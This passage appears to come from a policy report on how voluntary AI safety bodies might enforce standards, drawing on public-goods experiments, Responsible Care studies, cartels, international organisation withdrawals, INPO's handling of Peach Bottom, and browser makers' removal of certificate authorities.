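*Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision* (Charness and Yang, 2008) reports the experiment closest to a real split. Nine people began in three groups of three. After every three rounds, they could leave their group, exclude other members by majority vote, and merge with another group if at least 60% of each side agreed.

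In one version, larger groups were always more productive, with the multiplier rising from 1.46 in a group of three to 2.58 in a group of nine. In the other version, it stopped rising at 1.6, once a group had four members. Excluding rounds after the last vote, players contributed 91% of their tokens in the first version and 84% in the second. Contributions in groups with fixed membership fell to between 20% and 30%.

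The two versions of the experiment differed much more in how long groups lasted. When the gains from size continued beyond four members, 78% of groups with four or more members stayed intact from one set of rounds to the next. When the gains stopped at four, only 43% did, and players left or voted each other out far more often. So people can follow a standard closely and still split if a larger group gives them nothing extra. The published version, Charness and Yang (2014), also partly attributes the high contributions to the gains from size.

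Players were most likely to leave when they gave more than the rest of their group, and when other groups contributed a lot. This fits Hirschman's worry that the members who care most about quality will leave first. A split could therefore produce a stricter rival rather than a laxer one, if careful labs left a weak body to set up their own. The weak body would then be left with the labs that most needed policing.

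Exclusion in this game could be temporary. About a third of the players (39 of 117) gave little at first but later gave almost everything, and a lifetime ban could have shut many of them out. In another experiment, Solda and Villeval found that how well excluded players cooperate after returning depends on how long they were excluded and what they think the others intended by it. A body that suspended a lab would therefore do well to explain its reasons and make clear how the lab can return.

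Voluntary groups can also succeed when the lowest effort determines everyone's result. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) studied such a game, in which players could leave or merge groups and larger groups were more productive by design. Large, efficient groups prevailed in most of the communities, and players who had doubts at first came to follow the norm. But a player who left one of these groups could no longer lower its result, whereas a reckless AI lab can still cause a disaster after it leaves a safety body.

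### Refusing to join when others stay outside

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) describes an experiment with 164 people. In one version, the payoffs matched the table at the start of this section. Before each round, players could volunteer to bind themselves to contribute everything. The volunteers then voted, and the commitment took effect only if all of them agreed. They split its cost of 2 points, and players who had not volunteered still shared the benefits.

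If three of the four players bound themselves, each would earn about 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, and the outsider would get 44. Game theory predicts that the three should accept this, just as a few countries might keep a treaty going while others free ride. But groups with three volunteers went ahead only 23% of the time. When all four volunteered, groups went ahead 69% of the time, and 94% in the last five rounds.

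Players who had the option still contributed more on average, 10.6 points compared with 5.0 for players who did not. In another version, where contributions were more productive, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unfairness. This dislike made institutions harder to start, but most of those that did start included everyone.

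This result doesn't extend easily to larger groups. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), Detemple and Kosfeld compared groups of four, eight and twelve, with 308 people in total. Groups of four formed institutions in 39% of rounds, groups of eight in 15% and groups of twelve in 11%.

The main cause was the unanimity rule. About one player in five always voted against an institution that included most of the group but not everyone. At that rate, the chance of having no such player would be about 51% among three randomly chosen volunteers but only about 9% among eleven. The same players almost always voted yes when everybody had volunteered. In larger groups, players who had stayed out were also less likely to change their minds after a failed vote.

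Because Meta is unwilling to take part, SAFA's founders are in the same position as the three volunteers. If executives behaved like these students, the founders might give up because a major rival would stay outside. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go ahead anyway, which is closer to what game theory predicts, but they have not yet borne the costs. They can avoid one obstacle seen in the experiments by not giving every member a veto.

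### Punishing the people who give most

Penalties sometimes fall on people who cooperate. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on a public goods game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. Players in groups of four could pay to reduce each other's earnings. In some cities players punished almost only those who had contributed less than the punisher, but in others they often punished people who had contributed as much or more, which the researchers called antisocial punishment.

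When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common in places with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law. Some of it looked like revenge for earlier punishment. All seven laboratories that repeated the Gürerk experiment were in Europe, and Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against assuming the same result elsewhere.

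Craig Parks and Asako Stone found a related dislike of generosity in 2010. Participants played in groups where the researchers had scripted the other members' choices. One member gave a lot to the common pool and took little from it. Many participants wanted to expel this person, even though the generosity benefited them. Some said the generous member set a standard that made everyone else look bad, while others objected that the member broke the group's norms.

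An AI lab that did much more than a shared standard required might annoy its competitors for the same reason. If it delayed a model for extra tests, for example, customers and governments might ask why other labs had not done the same. Its competitors could hardly expel it for being too careful, but they could vote against its proposals or keep it off committees.

Voting rules can limit the punishment of high contributors. A few students at Brown also voted to expel high contributors, but they never came close to half of the group, so those players stayed. In the Herrmann experiment, any player could punish any other without anyone else's approval. A safety body that requires a majority vote before it imposes a penalty is less exposed to one member's spite, although a majority of careless members could still vote to penalize a careful one.

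### Enforcing a rule that people privately doubt

In 2005 Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy published a computer model of how people come to police a rule that most of them dislike. They called the problem the emperor's dilemma, after the story in which everyone praises clothes that do not exist. It works in four steps:

1. A few sincere believers criticise anyone near them who breaks the rule.
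2. Doubters who face enough criticism start to follow the rule.
3. Believers may suspect that these doubters are only pretending. Under stronger pressure, the doubters criticise rule-breakers too, so as to look sincere.
4. Other doubters cannot tell this pretence from real conviction. They see more people enforcing the rule, and some of them begin to enforce it as well.

Suppose 20 people stand in a circle and each watches the two nearest people on each side. Two believers stand next to each other, and the other 18 people are doubters. A doubter follows the rule if at least a quarter of the people they watch are enforcing it, and helps enforce it if at least half are. The doubters beside the believers see two enforcers among four people, so they join in. The next doubters along then see one believer and one new enforcer, so they join in too. This continues around the circle until all 18 doubters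 are enforcing a rule that none of them supports.

If all 20 people can see one another, each doubter sees only two enforcers among the 19 others, about 11%, and ignores them. Centola and colleagues likewise found in simulations that a small cluster of believers could start a cascade when people saw only their neighbours, but not when they saw the whole population.

The White House Accord has only six companies, so a few believers would be a large share of the group. With the same thresholds, two believers would make up 40% of the companies that each of the others watches, enough for the other four to follow the rule but not to enforce it. Three believers would make up 60%, and all six companies would enforce it.

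Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested part of this idea in 2009. In one experiment, people at a wine tasting had good reason to doubt the verdict they saw the rest of their group give, but many went along with it. They then rated the other tasters. Those who had conformed criticised the lone dissenter in public ratings but were kinder in private ones. A second experiment, in which people judged an academic text, had a similar result. In a third, observers thought that a person who enforced a norm believed in it more sincerely, so criticising a dissenter in public is an effective way to hide one's own doubts.

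Something similar may have happened at Brown, where students who contributed less cast more votes against low contributors. They may have wanted to look cooperative, or just wanted others to contribute more. Cinyabuguma and colleagues did not test which.

The wine tasters had little to lose by dissenting, and nobody could expel them. A safety researcher whose career depends on the approval of colleagues has more reason to join in. So when every lab in a body condemns one that criticises a rule, this is weak evidence that they all support the rule. Anonymous surveys or secret ballots would better show what they think.

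### From students to companies

At Brown, a successful vote to expel someone cost the voter about one US cent, and students earned about $25 for the whole session. People may pay a cent because they are angry with a cheat. The directors of an AI company would have to justify a decision that could lose the company a partner or a customer, and they might have more time to calm down. But higher stakes also make cheating much more tempting, so it is hard to say whether students cooperate more or less than companies would.

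The players also had the same income, vote and ability to harm or help the group, so nobody was indispensable in the way that a lab with the best model might be. The expulsion experiments therefore cannot show whether members would remove a company whose departure would ruin the body's reputation or leave the most dangerous models outside it.

The players knew exactly what everyone had contributed, which helps explain why the groups at Brown expelled only the lowest contributors or those just above them. An AI safety body would have less certain evidence, and the risk of false alarms might make its members more reluctant to expel anyone.

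Most of the players knew which round would be the last. AI companies don't know this, but a lab that expected to gain a lasting lead soon might act as if the last round were near, because it would no longer need its rivals' cooperation. Cooperation collapsed in the last round at Brown, which suggests that a lab could stop cooperating even after a long period of good behaviour.

The experimenters imposed the loss of income that followed expulsion. At Brown, they halved expelled players' income, and in Bonn, they excluded expelled players from the common project entirely. SAFA would have no power to impose such losses, so the high contributions in these two experiments are better evidence about bodies like FINRA than about a voluntary association. Charness and Yang's experiment is closer to the voluntary case because its players had other groups to join.

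## Statistical studies of industry programmes, cartels and international organisations

Companies and countries choose which bodies to join, so comparisons of members with non-members have to allow for differences that existed before the members joined. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is unusually well suited to such comparisons because many American chemical firms stayed out of it and federal law requires plants to report their toxic emissions every year.

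### Responsible Care and pollution

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals for which the law treats a smaller spill as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

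The firms that belonged to the programme in 1990 tended to be larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they were dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business. Over the next six years, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. Lenox attributed the whole industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

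When King and Lenox ran a stricter test, comparing each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

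Members scored their own progress in these years. The trade association's policy was to remove firms that persistently ignored the programme, but it never expelled one, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". From 1996 the board did apply some pressure by giving the names of lagging firms to a committee, whose members urged the firms to do more, and some firms reportedly resigned as a result, according to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*.

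King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving to protect their reputations or that dirty firms were rushing to join. The firms that left between 1991 and 1996 looked much like those that stayed. Hirschman's worry that the most careful members leave first did not come true here, even though they shared a label with some of the worst polluters. Firms that left also lost the association's lobbying and services such as training and market information.

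Firms' reasons for joining can distort all these comparisons. The programme would look worse than it was if firms joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, and better if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) addresses this with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a firm joins but has no direct effect on the result. For example, local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme would then cost Dow less, because it would have to do some of the work anyway. But that pressure would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

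*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used this method on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so an increase of that size would offset about four years of the decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study mostly found no change in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in only some of its calculations. The method would also fail if Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to plants in Louisiana. But none of these studies found that the average member cut its pollution because of the programme.

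### Fewer accidents at the same plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable effect on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports a higher yearly accident rate for members (1.59 per 100 plants) than for non-members (1.12). The 69.3% figure depends on an estimate that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. Firms with dangerous plants may well have been keener to join, but that is a very large gap to infer from a statistical model. The result was also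 significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than economists usually prefer.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran got this estimate using an instrumental variable based on air-pollution law. Some firms had to cut certain hazardous air pollutants whether or not they joined, which made joining cheaper for them. The equipment that captures these pollutants does little to prevent falls or explosions, so it should not affect accidents directly.

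The study also used matching, which pairs each member's plant with a non-member's plant that is similar on measures such as size. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of roughly 30% when measured against members' actual accident rate. Matching cannot correct for dangers missing from the data, such as old pipework, so it understates the benefit if members' plants had more of them. The instrument can correct for these dangers, but only if the assumption about air-pollution law is right. The programme therefore probably prevented some accidents, and 30% is a safer guess than 69%.

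The difference in method explains why one accident estimate is more than four times the other, but not why accidents fell and pollution did not, because the pollution and accident studies both used instruments. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to what firms stood to gain. A plant with fewer accidents pays less for insurance and legal claims, and its workers want to avoid being hurt, so managers can achieve a lot at low cost by giving safety more attention. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals involved. Chief executives of leading firms also put pressure on laggards at quarterly regional meetings, which may have been enough to bring about inexpensive changes in habits but not to make a firm rebuild a plant.

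An AI safety standard without penalties could have similarly uneven results. A lab loses money if thieves steal its model or if its own agents damage its systems, so it has reason to follow rules meant to prevent both. Testing whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon mostly protects people outside the company, so labs are more likely to neglect rules that require it if nobody enforces them.

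### What outside inspection added

The chemical association announced in 2002 that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). By 2002 the programme also required less beyond the law than it once had, because government rules covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

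In the published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from between 1996 and 2010 to test whether members' emissions changed more than other plants' emissions after certification became compulsory. They found no statistically significant effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. A small benefit could still have gone undetected, especially for accidents, which are rare.

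The results may have been disappointing because the auditors were checking management systems. A company had to show that it had procedures for setting goals and tracking progress, but it did not have to reach a particular level of emissions to be certified. In Nash's example from chemical distribution, this kind of inspection might confirm that a firm has a written procedure for unloading dangerous chemicals from trucks, but would not involve watching anyone unload a truck.

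Studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also relies on outside audits, are more encouraging. The two that Vidovic and colleagues regard as the most systematic both found that certified plants cut pollution more than others did. Outside audits can therefore accompany real improvement, but adding them to Responsible Care seems to have changed little. The White House Accord's signatories have also agreed to hire outside auditors. It will matter whether those auditors test the companies' models and safeguards themselves or only confirm that the companies have a process for doing so.

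These studies provide little evidence on whether certification drove members away. In the 2013 version, each plant counts as a member or a non-member for the whole period, even if its owner joined or left partway through. A firm's resignation to avoid an audit would therefore not have shown up as an effect of enforcement.

### Who joins when nobody can be expelled

Without penalties, a programme may attract firms that want its reputation but do not intend to follow its rules. Lenox calls these firms "laggards" and distinguishes them from "loners", which behave well without joining. Outsiders who treat membership as a sign of quality will then trust the laggards too much and the loners too little.

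In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four American trade association programmes for chemical manufacturers, chemical distributors, textile makers, and the forest and paper industry. They linked adverse selection to the absence of explicit sanctions, and argued that a credible threat of expulsion can keep poor performers from joining. Nash's own ranking of the programmes puts those of the distributors and the forest industry highest, because both could expel members. The chemical manufacturers mainly relied on telling a firm's peers that it was lagging, and the textile makers relied on peer pressure alone.

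Data on hundreds of firms can show quite reliably whether dirty firms were more likely to join a particular programme. But each programme is only a single case for testing whether sanctions made the difference, so Lenox and Nash had only four cases. If sanctions had no effect and each programme were as likely to attract dirty firms as clean ones, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that the two programmes with sanctions attracted clean firms and the two without attracted dirty ones. Adding more firms from the same four industries would not reduce that chance.

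The programmes differed in more than their penalties. The chemical distributors were under pressure from their suppliers, because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check distributors' safety practices. Contracts allowed manufacturers to audit distributors at any time, and many distributors wanted a single shared audit instead. Manufacturers could also stop doing business with a distributor that performed badly, which could have made careless distributors comply even if the association had no power to expel them.

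The distributors' association used that power in 1992, when it suspended several companies for missing a deadline to assess themselves. All of them later met the requirement and came back. In 1995 it terminated three memberships because the companies refused to have an outside body check their policies. After it voted in 1998 to require on-site audits, nine more companies lost their membership for refusing them. The association kept the names of these companies secret.

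### How long cartels last

Price-fixing cartels offer more cases to study than industry safety programmes do, and many kept detailed records that later came out in court. In a 2006 review of the research, the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many fell apart within a year and others survived for decades.

Cheating ended cartels less often than textbooks suggest. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels had more trouble with new competitors and with adjusting their agreements when conditions changed. Arguments over how to share the market affected almost every cartel they examined closely and ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes. Members of a safety body could have similar arguments each time a new type of model made the old rules unsuitable.

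In 2011 Levenstein and Suslow published a statistical study of international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. Prosecution ended most of them. Cartels were less likely to break up on their own if they had agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales differed from the plan. The citric acid cartel of the early 1990s had such a scheme, under which a company that sold more than its share could be required to buy from one that had sold less. A larger breach cost the company more, and the cartel continued. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats, for example with a price war, were more likely to break up.

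Cartels that punish members harshly may collapse for other reasons, because members are most likely to retaliate when a cartel is already in trouble. A price war can also be part of a working agreement, as Green and Porter's model showed. The evidence for compensation is a little stronger, because members usually agree on it before a dispute begins. Compensation requires clear sales records, since what a company owes depends on how much it sold. Many cartels had a trade association or an outside accountant collect those figures.

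King came to a compatible view. According to the Tuck School of Business, King sees successful industry programmes as having outside pressure to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change.

A secret price agreement is an imperfect model for an open safety agreement. Cartel members cannot ask a court to enforce their deal, and authorities offer lenient treatment to a member that confesses. A safety body can openly publish its rules, sign contracts with members and hire auditors, and it may have government support, so it may survive breaches that would destroy a cartel. But a cartel that holds together raises its members' profits, while a safety body asks its members to spend money for benefits that may be hard to see. The care a lab takes over testing is also much harder to measure than the tonnes of citric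 acid a cartel member sells.

Newcomers threaten both cartels and safety standards, for different reasons. A cartel's high prices attract them to its market. A safety standard doesn't attract them in this way, but a new AI developer that ignores it can spend less on testing and release its models sooner.

### Countries that withdraw or face suspension

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have built the main dataset on how countries leave international organisations. In their 2019 study of 493 organisations since 1945, they found about 200 withdrawals, or around three a year worldwide, although most countries belong to dozens of organisations. Their 2025 book, *Exit from International Organizations*, extends the work to 534 organisations and 198 states over more than a century, and also covers suspensions.

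Withdrawals were more likely when a country's political preferences had moved away from those of the other members. Nationalist governments were not the main cause, although commentators often blame them. The book argues that many countries use withdrawal to bargain for changes to the organisation, and that leaving damages their reputation and their cooperation with others. A departure may therefore be temporary. The United States left UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and announced another withdrawal in 2025.

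Exits spread to some extent. In the 2019 study, a country was more likely to leave an organisation that others had already left. Britain and Singapore left UNESCO in 1985, a year after the United States. This does not prove that one exit caused the next, because members may leave for the same reason, and Britain shared many of the American complaints about how UNESCO was run. The effect of exits also depends on the number of members. An organisation with 150 members can lose three and keep most of its budget and influence, while three departures would halve the White House Accord.

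Suspension is more relevant to enforcement, because the organisation imposes it. It often follows a coup, and it can work as intended. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras after a coup in 2009 and readmitted it in 2011, once its deposed president was able to return home.

ECOWAS, West Africa's economic and political bloc, suspended Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger after a series of coups between 2020 and 2023. It also imposed heavy economic sanctions on Mali and Niger, and threatened to send troops into Niger. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger founded their own alliance in September 2023, announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, and formally left a year later. Guinea did not join them. Enforcement was clearly part of the reason for this split, but the three departing governments also shared a border region, an insurgency and a hostility to French influence.

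Honduras had no suspended neighbours to ally with, whereas ECOWAS had four members suspended at the same time, and three of them left together. The game-theory models suggested that members may be able to leave together even when none would gain by leaving alone. A safety body that suspended two or three labs at once for the same breach would run a similar risk of losing them together, particularly if those labs already thought the rule was wrong.

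### Automatic expulsion from the UN Global Compact

The United Nations Global Compact is a voluntary initiative, launched in 2000, whose members promise to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Each company must regularly publish a report on its progress. The Compact publicly listed companies that missed their deadline as failing to communicate, and removed those that still had not reported a year later. By early 2011 it had expelled about 2,000 companies, roughly a quarter of those that had joined, and had around 6,000 left.

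These mass expulsions did not break up the Compact. It has since grown to more than 20,000 companies, and the expelled firms did not found a rival. Jette Steen Knudsen's 2011 study found that small firms were more likely to be expelled than large ones. Many of the expelled firms had probably lost interest and had little reason to organise against a body whose demands they could meet by submitting a report, and which they could apply to rejoin.

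A fixed deadline leaves little to argue about, because the body enforcing it does not have to decide whether a company behaved badly. A company that loses its place also has no reason to think its competitors singled it out. But the Compact enforced only the duty to report, so it would remove a well-behaved firm that forgot to report, while a firm with a poor human rights record could stay in by describing its policies on time.

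An AI safety body could adopt a rule of this type for audit reports or incident disclosures. The Compact could lose thousands of small firms without much harm, but a body with a handful of members would find it much harder to expel a leading developer over a late document, and the other members would be tempted to extend the deadline. An automatic suspension that ended when the report arrived would put less strain on the body, and the distributors' experience in 1992 suggests it could work.

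### The bodies missing from the data

Most of these studies leave out bodies that failed early, which would be the most useful for judging the risks of enforcement. Suppose industries set up ten safety bodies every year. Five collapse after one year because of a fight over penalties, and the other five last twenty years. At any time there would be five short-lived bodies and a hundred long-lived ones. A researcher who studied all the bodies in existence would find that 95% were durable, although half of those ever set up had failed after a year.

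Cartel studies have a similar problem. Authorities have more time to discover a cartel that lasts ten years than one that collapses in six months, and they may never learn of one that stays secret until it ends. The data on international organisations are better in this respect, because founding an organisation by treaty usually leaves a public record, even if the organisation later fails.

Industry safety programmes are also rare. Nash counted only about seven environmental codes among thousands of national trade associations in the United States. That count would leave out associations that considered a code but dropped it because members threatened to resign, as well as codes that their drafters weakened until nobody objected.

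Researchers can also measure a programme's effects only if some firms stay outside it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join at about the same time, leaving no outsiders to compare with members. This makes the nuclear industry's INPO hard to study statistically. Responsible Care became the standard example partly because many firms could refuse to join, so the statistical evidence comes mostly from a programme with unusually weak control over its industry.

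Bodies that have no penalties for breaking their rules, such as the Frontier Model Forum, may appear in the data, but they cannot show how a member would respond to a penalty.

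## Bodies that disciplined or expelled members and did not split

In the American nuclear industry, the market for web security certificates and the brokerage industry, executives can lose their jobs or firms can go out of business after a serious breach of the common rules. Members have argued, sued and sold their businesses, but they have not founded rival bodies. Each system finds and punishes breaches differently.

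| | Nuclear plants | Web certificates | Brokerages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a breach | INPO's inspectors and the government regulator | Outside researchers, browser makers and auditors | FINRA's examiners and market monitors |
| Who decides the penalty | INPO gives grades, but only the regulator can shut a plant | Each browser maker separately | A FINRA panel, with appeal to the SEC |
| What the member can lose | Its standing, cheaper insurance and its managers | Almost all its customers | The right to deal with the public |
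| What happens if it leaves | It may lose its insurance | Browsers still apply their rules to it | It has to stop most brokerage business |

### Nuclear plants and their grades

INPO sets standards that go beyond the law. Its directors told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that before the Three Mile Island accident, the industry had equated safety with following regulations.

In a full INPO review, 18 to 25 experts visit a plant, observe daily work and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. If they find a large enough gap, they document it and its causes as an "area for improvement", and INPO works with the plant to close it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5.

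INPO never shows its grades to outsiders, but at an annual conference its president takes the chief executives of competing utilities into a private room and reads out every plant's grade. Around 2010, a chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. About 10–15% of plants were then graded 3 or 4, or roughly seven to ten of the country's 66 sites. At the dinner for all attendees, INPO named only the plants that got a 1, the top grade.

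INPO's formal penalties are mild by comparison. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) explains that if a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive contacts the member's chief executive, then its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Every company licensed to run a commercial plant in the United States has been a member continuously, so INPO has apparently never had to suspend one.

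Leaving INPO would put a utility's insurance at risk. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to plants and receives INPO's evaluation reports. Utilities pay lower premiums for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and NEIL's board could consider withdrawing its cover. No utility has tried to leave. INPO also has to make sure that the NRC finds out if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner does not report it.

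### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO's best-known confrontation with a member concerned the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which the Philadelphia Electric Company ran. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company's own president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC, with the comment that it raised "no new substantive issues". By Pate's account, events unfolded as follows:

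1. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining. They told the chief executive, James Everett, that managers were unwilling to confront poor work.
2. INPO came back early, in December 1985, and graded the plant 5. Management was so defensive at the closing meeting that Pate wrote Everett a special letter about it.
3. Pate met Everett and Austin privately in April 1986 after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. The NRC voiced similar concerns that summer. In late 1986 INPO raised the grade to 4.
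4. The company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room shifts more professional. The operators resented them. When the engineers' complaints to management achieved nothing, they told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty.
5. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.
6. At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August without properly consulting the panel, whose members thought that it ignored failings at head office. In September INPO graded the plant 5 again.
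7. In December the company refused to let INPO see its internal interviews about the sleeping, then gave way when Pate insisted. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games and rubber-band fights.
8. Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 told the board that the company had made scapegoats of the operators while nobody at head office had answered for the failures. Pate asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

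The NRC had also rejected the company's approach. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that in September 1987 the NRC's chairman gave the executives what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard from the chairman. But the executives kept their jobs until Pate's letter became public. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that on 7 March the company named a new president and announced that Everett would retire after its annual meeting in April.

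Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. The dates at Peach Bottom support a more modest claim, though people in the industry came to see the case as proof of INPO's power. It is impressive that INPO identified the underlying management problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings did not fix it. Contract engineers, not INPO's inspectors, exposed the sleeping. The plant ran for more than a year after the first grade of 5. The insurer, NEIL, had been entitled to INPO's reports on the plant since November 1984, but its involvement was not enough to change the company's behaviour.

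INPO had much more influence once the NRC had shut the plant. The company then needed the NRC's permission to restart, and a letter in which the industry's own experts blamed its managers made that permission harder to get. INPO passed on what it knew to organisations that could do the company more harm than INPO could, and its letter contained no threat to suspend the company.

### Web certificates and the browsers' veto

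When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser keeps a list of the issuers it trusts. Almost any issuer on the list can vouch for almost any website, so one careless issuer puts nearly every site at risk. Unlike in the AI cases described earlier, expulsion removes this weakest-link danger, because once browsers reject an issuer's certificates, their users are no longer exposed to its mistakes.

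Certificate issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association founded in 2005. The forum cannot enforce them. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each decide which issuers their software trusts, and they apply their rules to members and non-members of the forum alike.

Browser makers have removed certificate issuers for several kinds of failure. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created more than 500 fake certificates. Someone used a fake certificate for Google's sites to spy on around 300,000 internet users, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The fraud came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Within days the main browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

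Symantec was much larger, with roughly 30% of the market. In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched public certificate logs and found certificates that Symantec should never have issued. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated, saying that only 127 certificates were wrong and that no customer had been harmed. Google nevertheless announced that Chrome would phase out trust in Symantec's existing certificates by October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert.

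Entrust, a certificate issuer, lost browsers' trust in 2024 without any known attack. It had issued about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information, and had been slow to cancel them because that would have inconvenienced customers. Google said that Entrust had also broken earlier promises to improve. Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates that November, and Mozilla and Apple followed. Entrust arranged to resell another issuer's certificates, then sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025. The same year, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, also for repeatedly failing to follow the rules.

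In each case the issuer's customers could buy a replacement from a competitor, often within minutes, so the browser makers could expel an issuer without losing much themselves. The other issuers gained, because they picked up the expelled company's customers. In the game-theory examples, by contrast, expulsion hurt the remaining members, which made the threat hard to believe.

### A vote that issuers won and then lost

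The browser makers can also change the rules when most issuers object. In 2019 certificates could last 825 days, and an issuer could reuse its checks on a website's owner for another 825 days, so an error could survive for about four and a half years. Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed cutting both periods to about 13 months. Most issuers disliked the idea, and Chris Bailey of Entrust complained that it addressed "hypothetical security issues" without a full analysis of its value. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) also cited a DigiCert survey in which 81% of responding customers opposed the change and 70% had no automated way to replace certificates.

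CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven of the browser makers and other software companies that voted supported the cut, but the issuers rejected it by 20 votes to 11. The proposal needed two-thirds of the issuers' votes and got 35%. Only one issuer, the non-profit Let's Encrypt, had supported an earlier proposal for shorter lifetimes, according to the security researcher Helme in *Ballot SC22*.

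In February 2020, less than six months after the issuers won the vote, Apple announced that from September its devices would reject new certificates that lasted more than 398 days. Issuers could still sell longer ones, but iPhone users would see an error when they visited a site that used one. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the forum soon wrote it into its rules.

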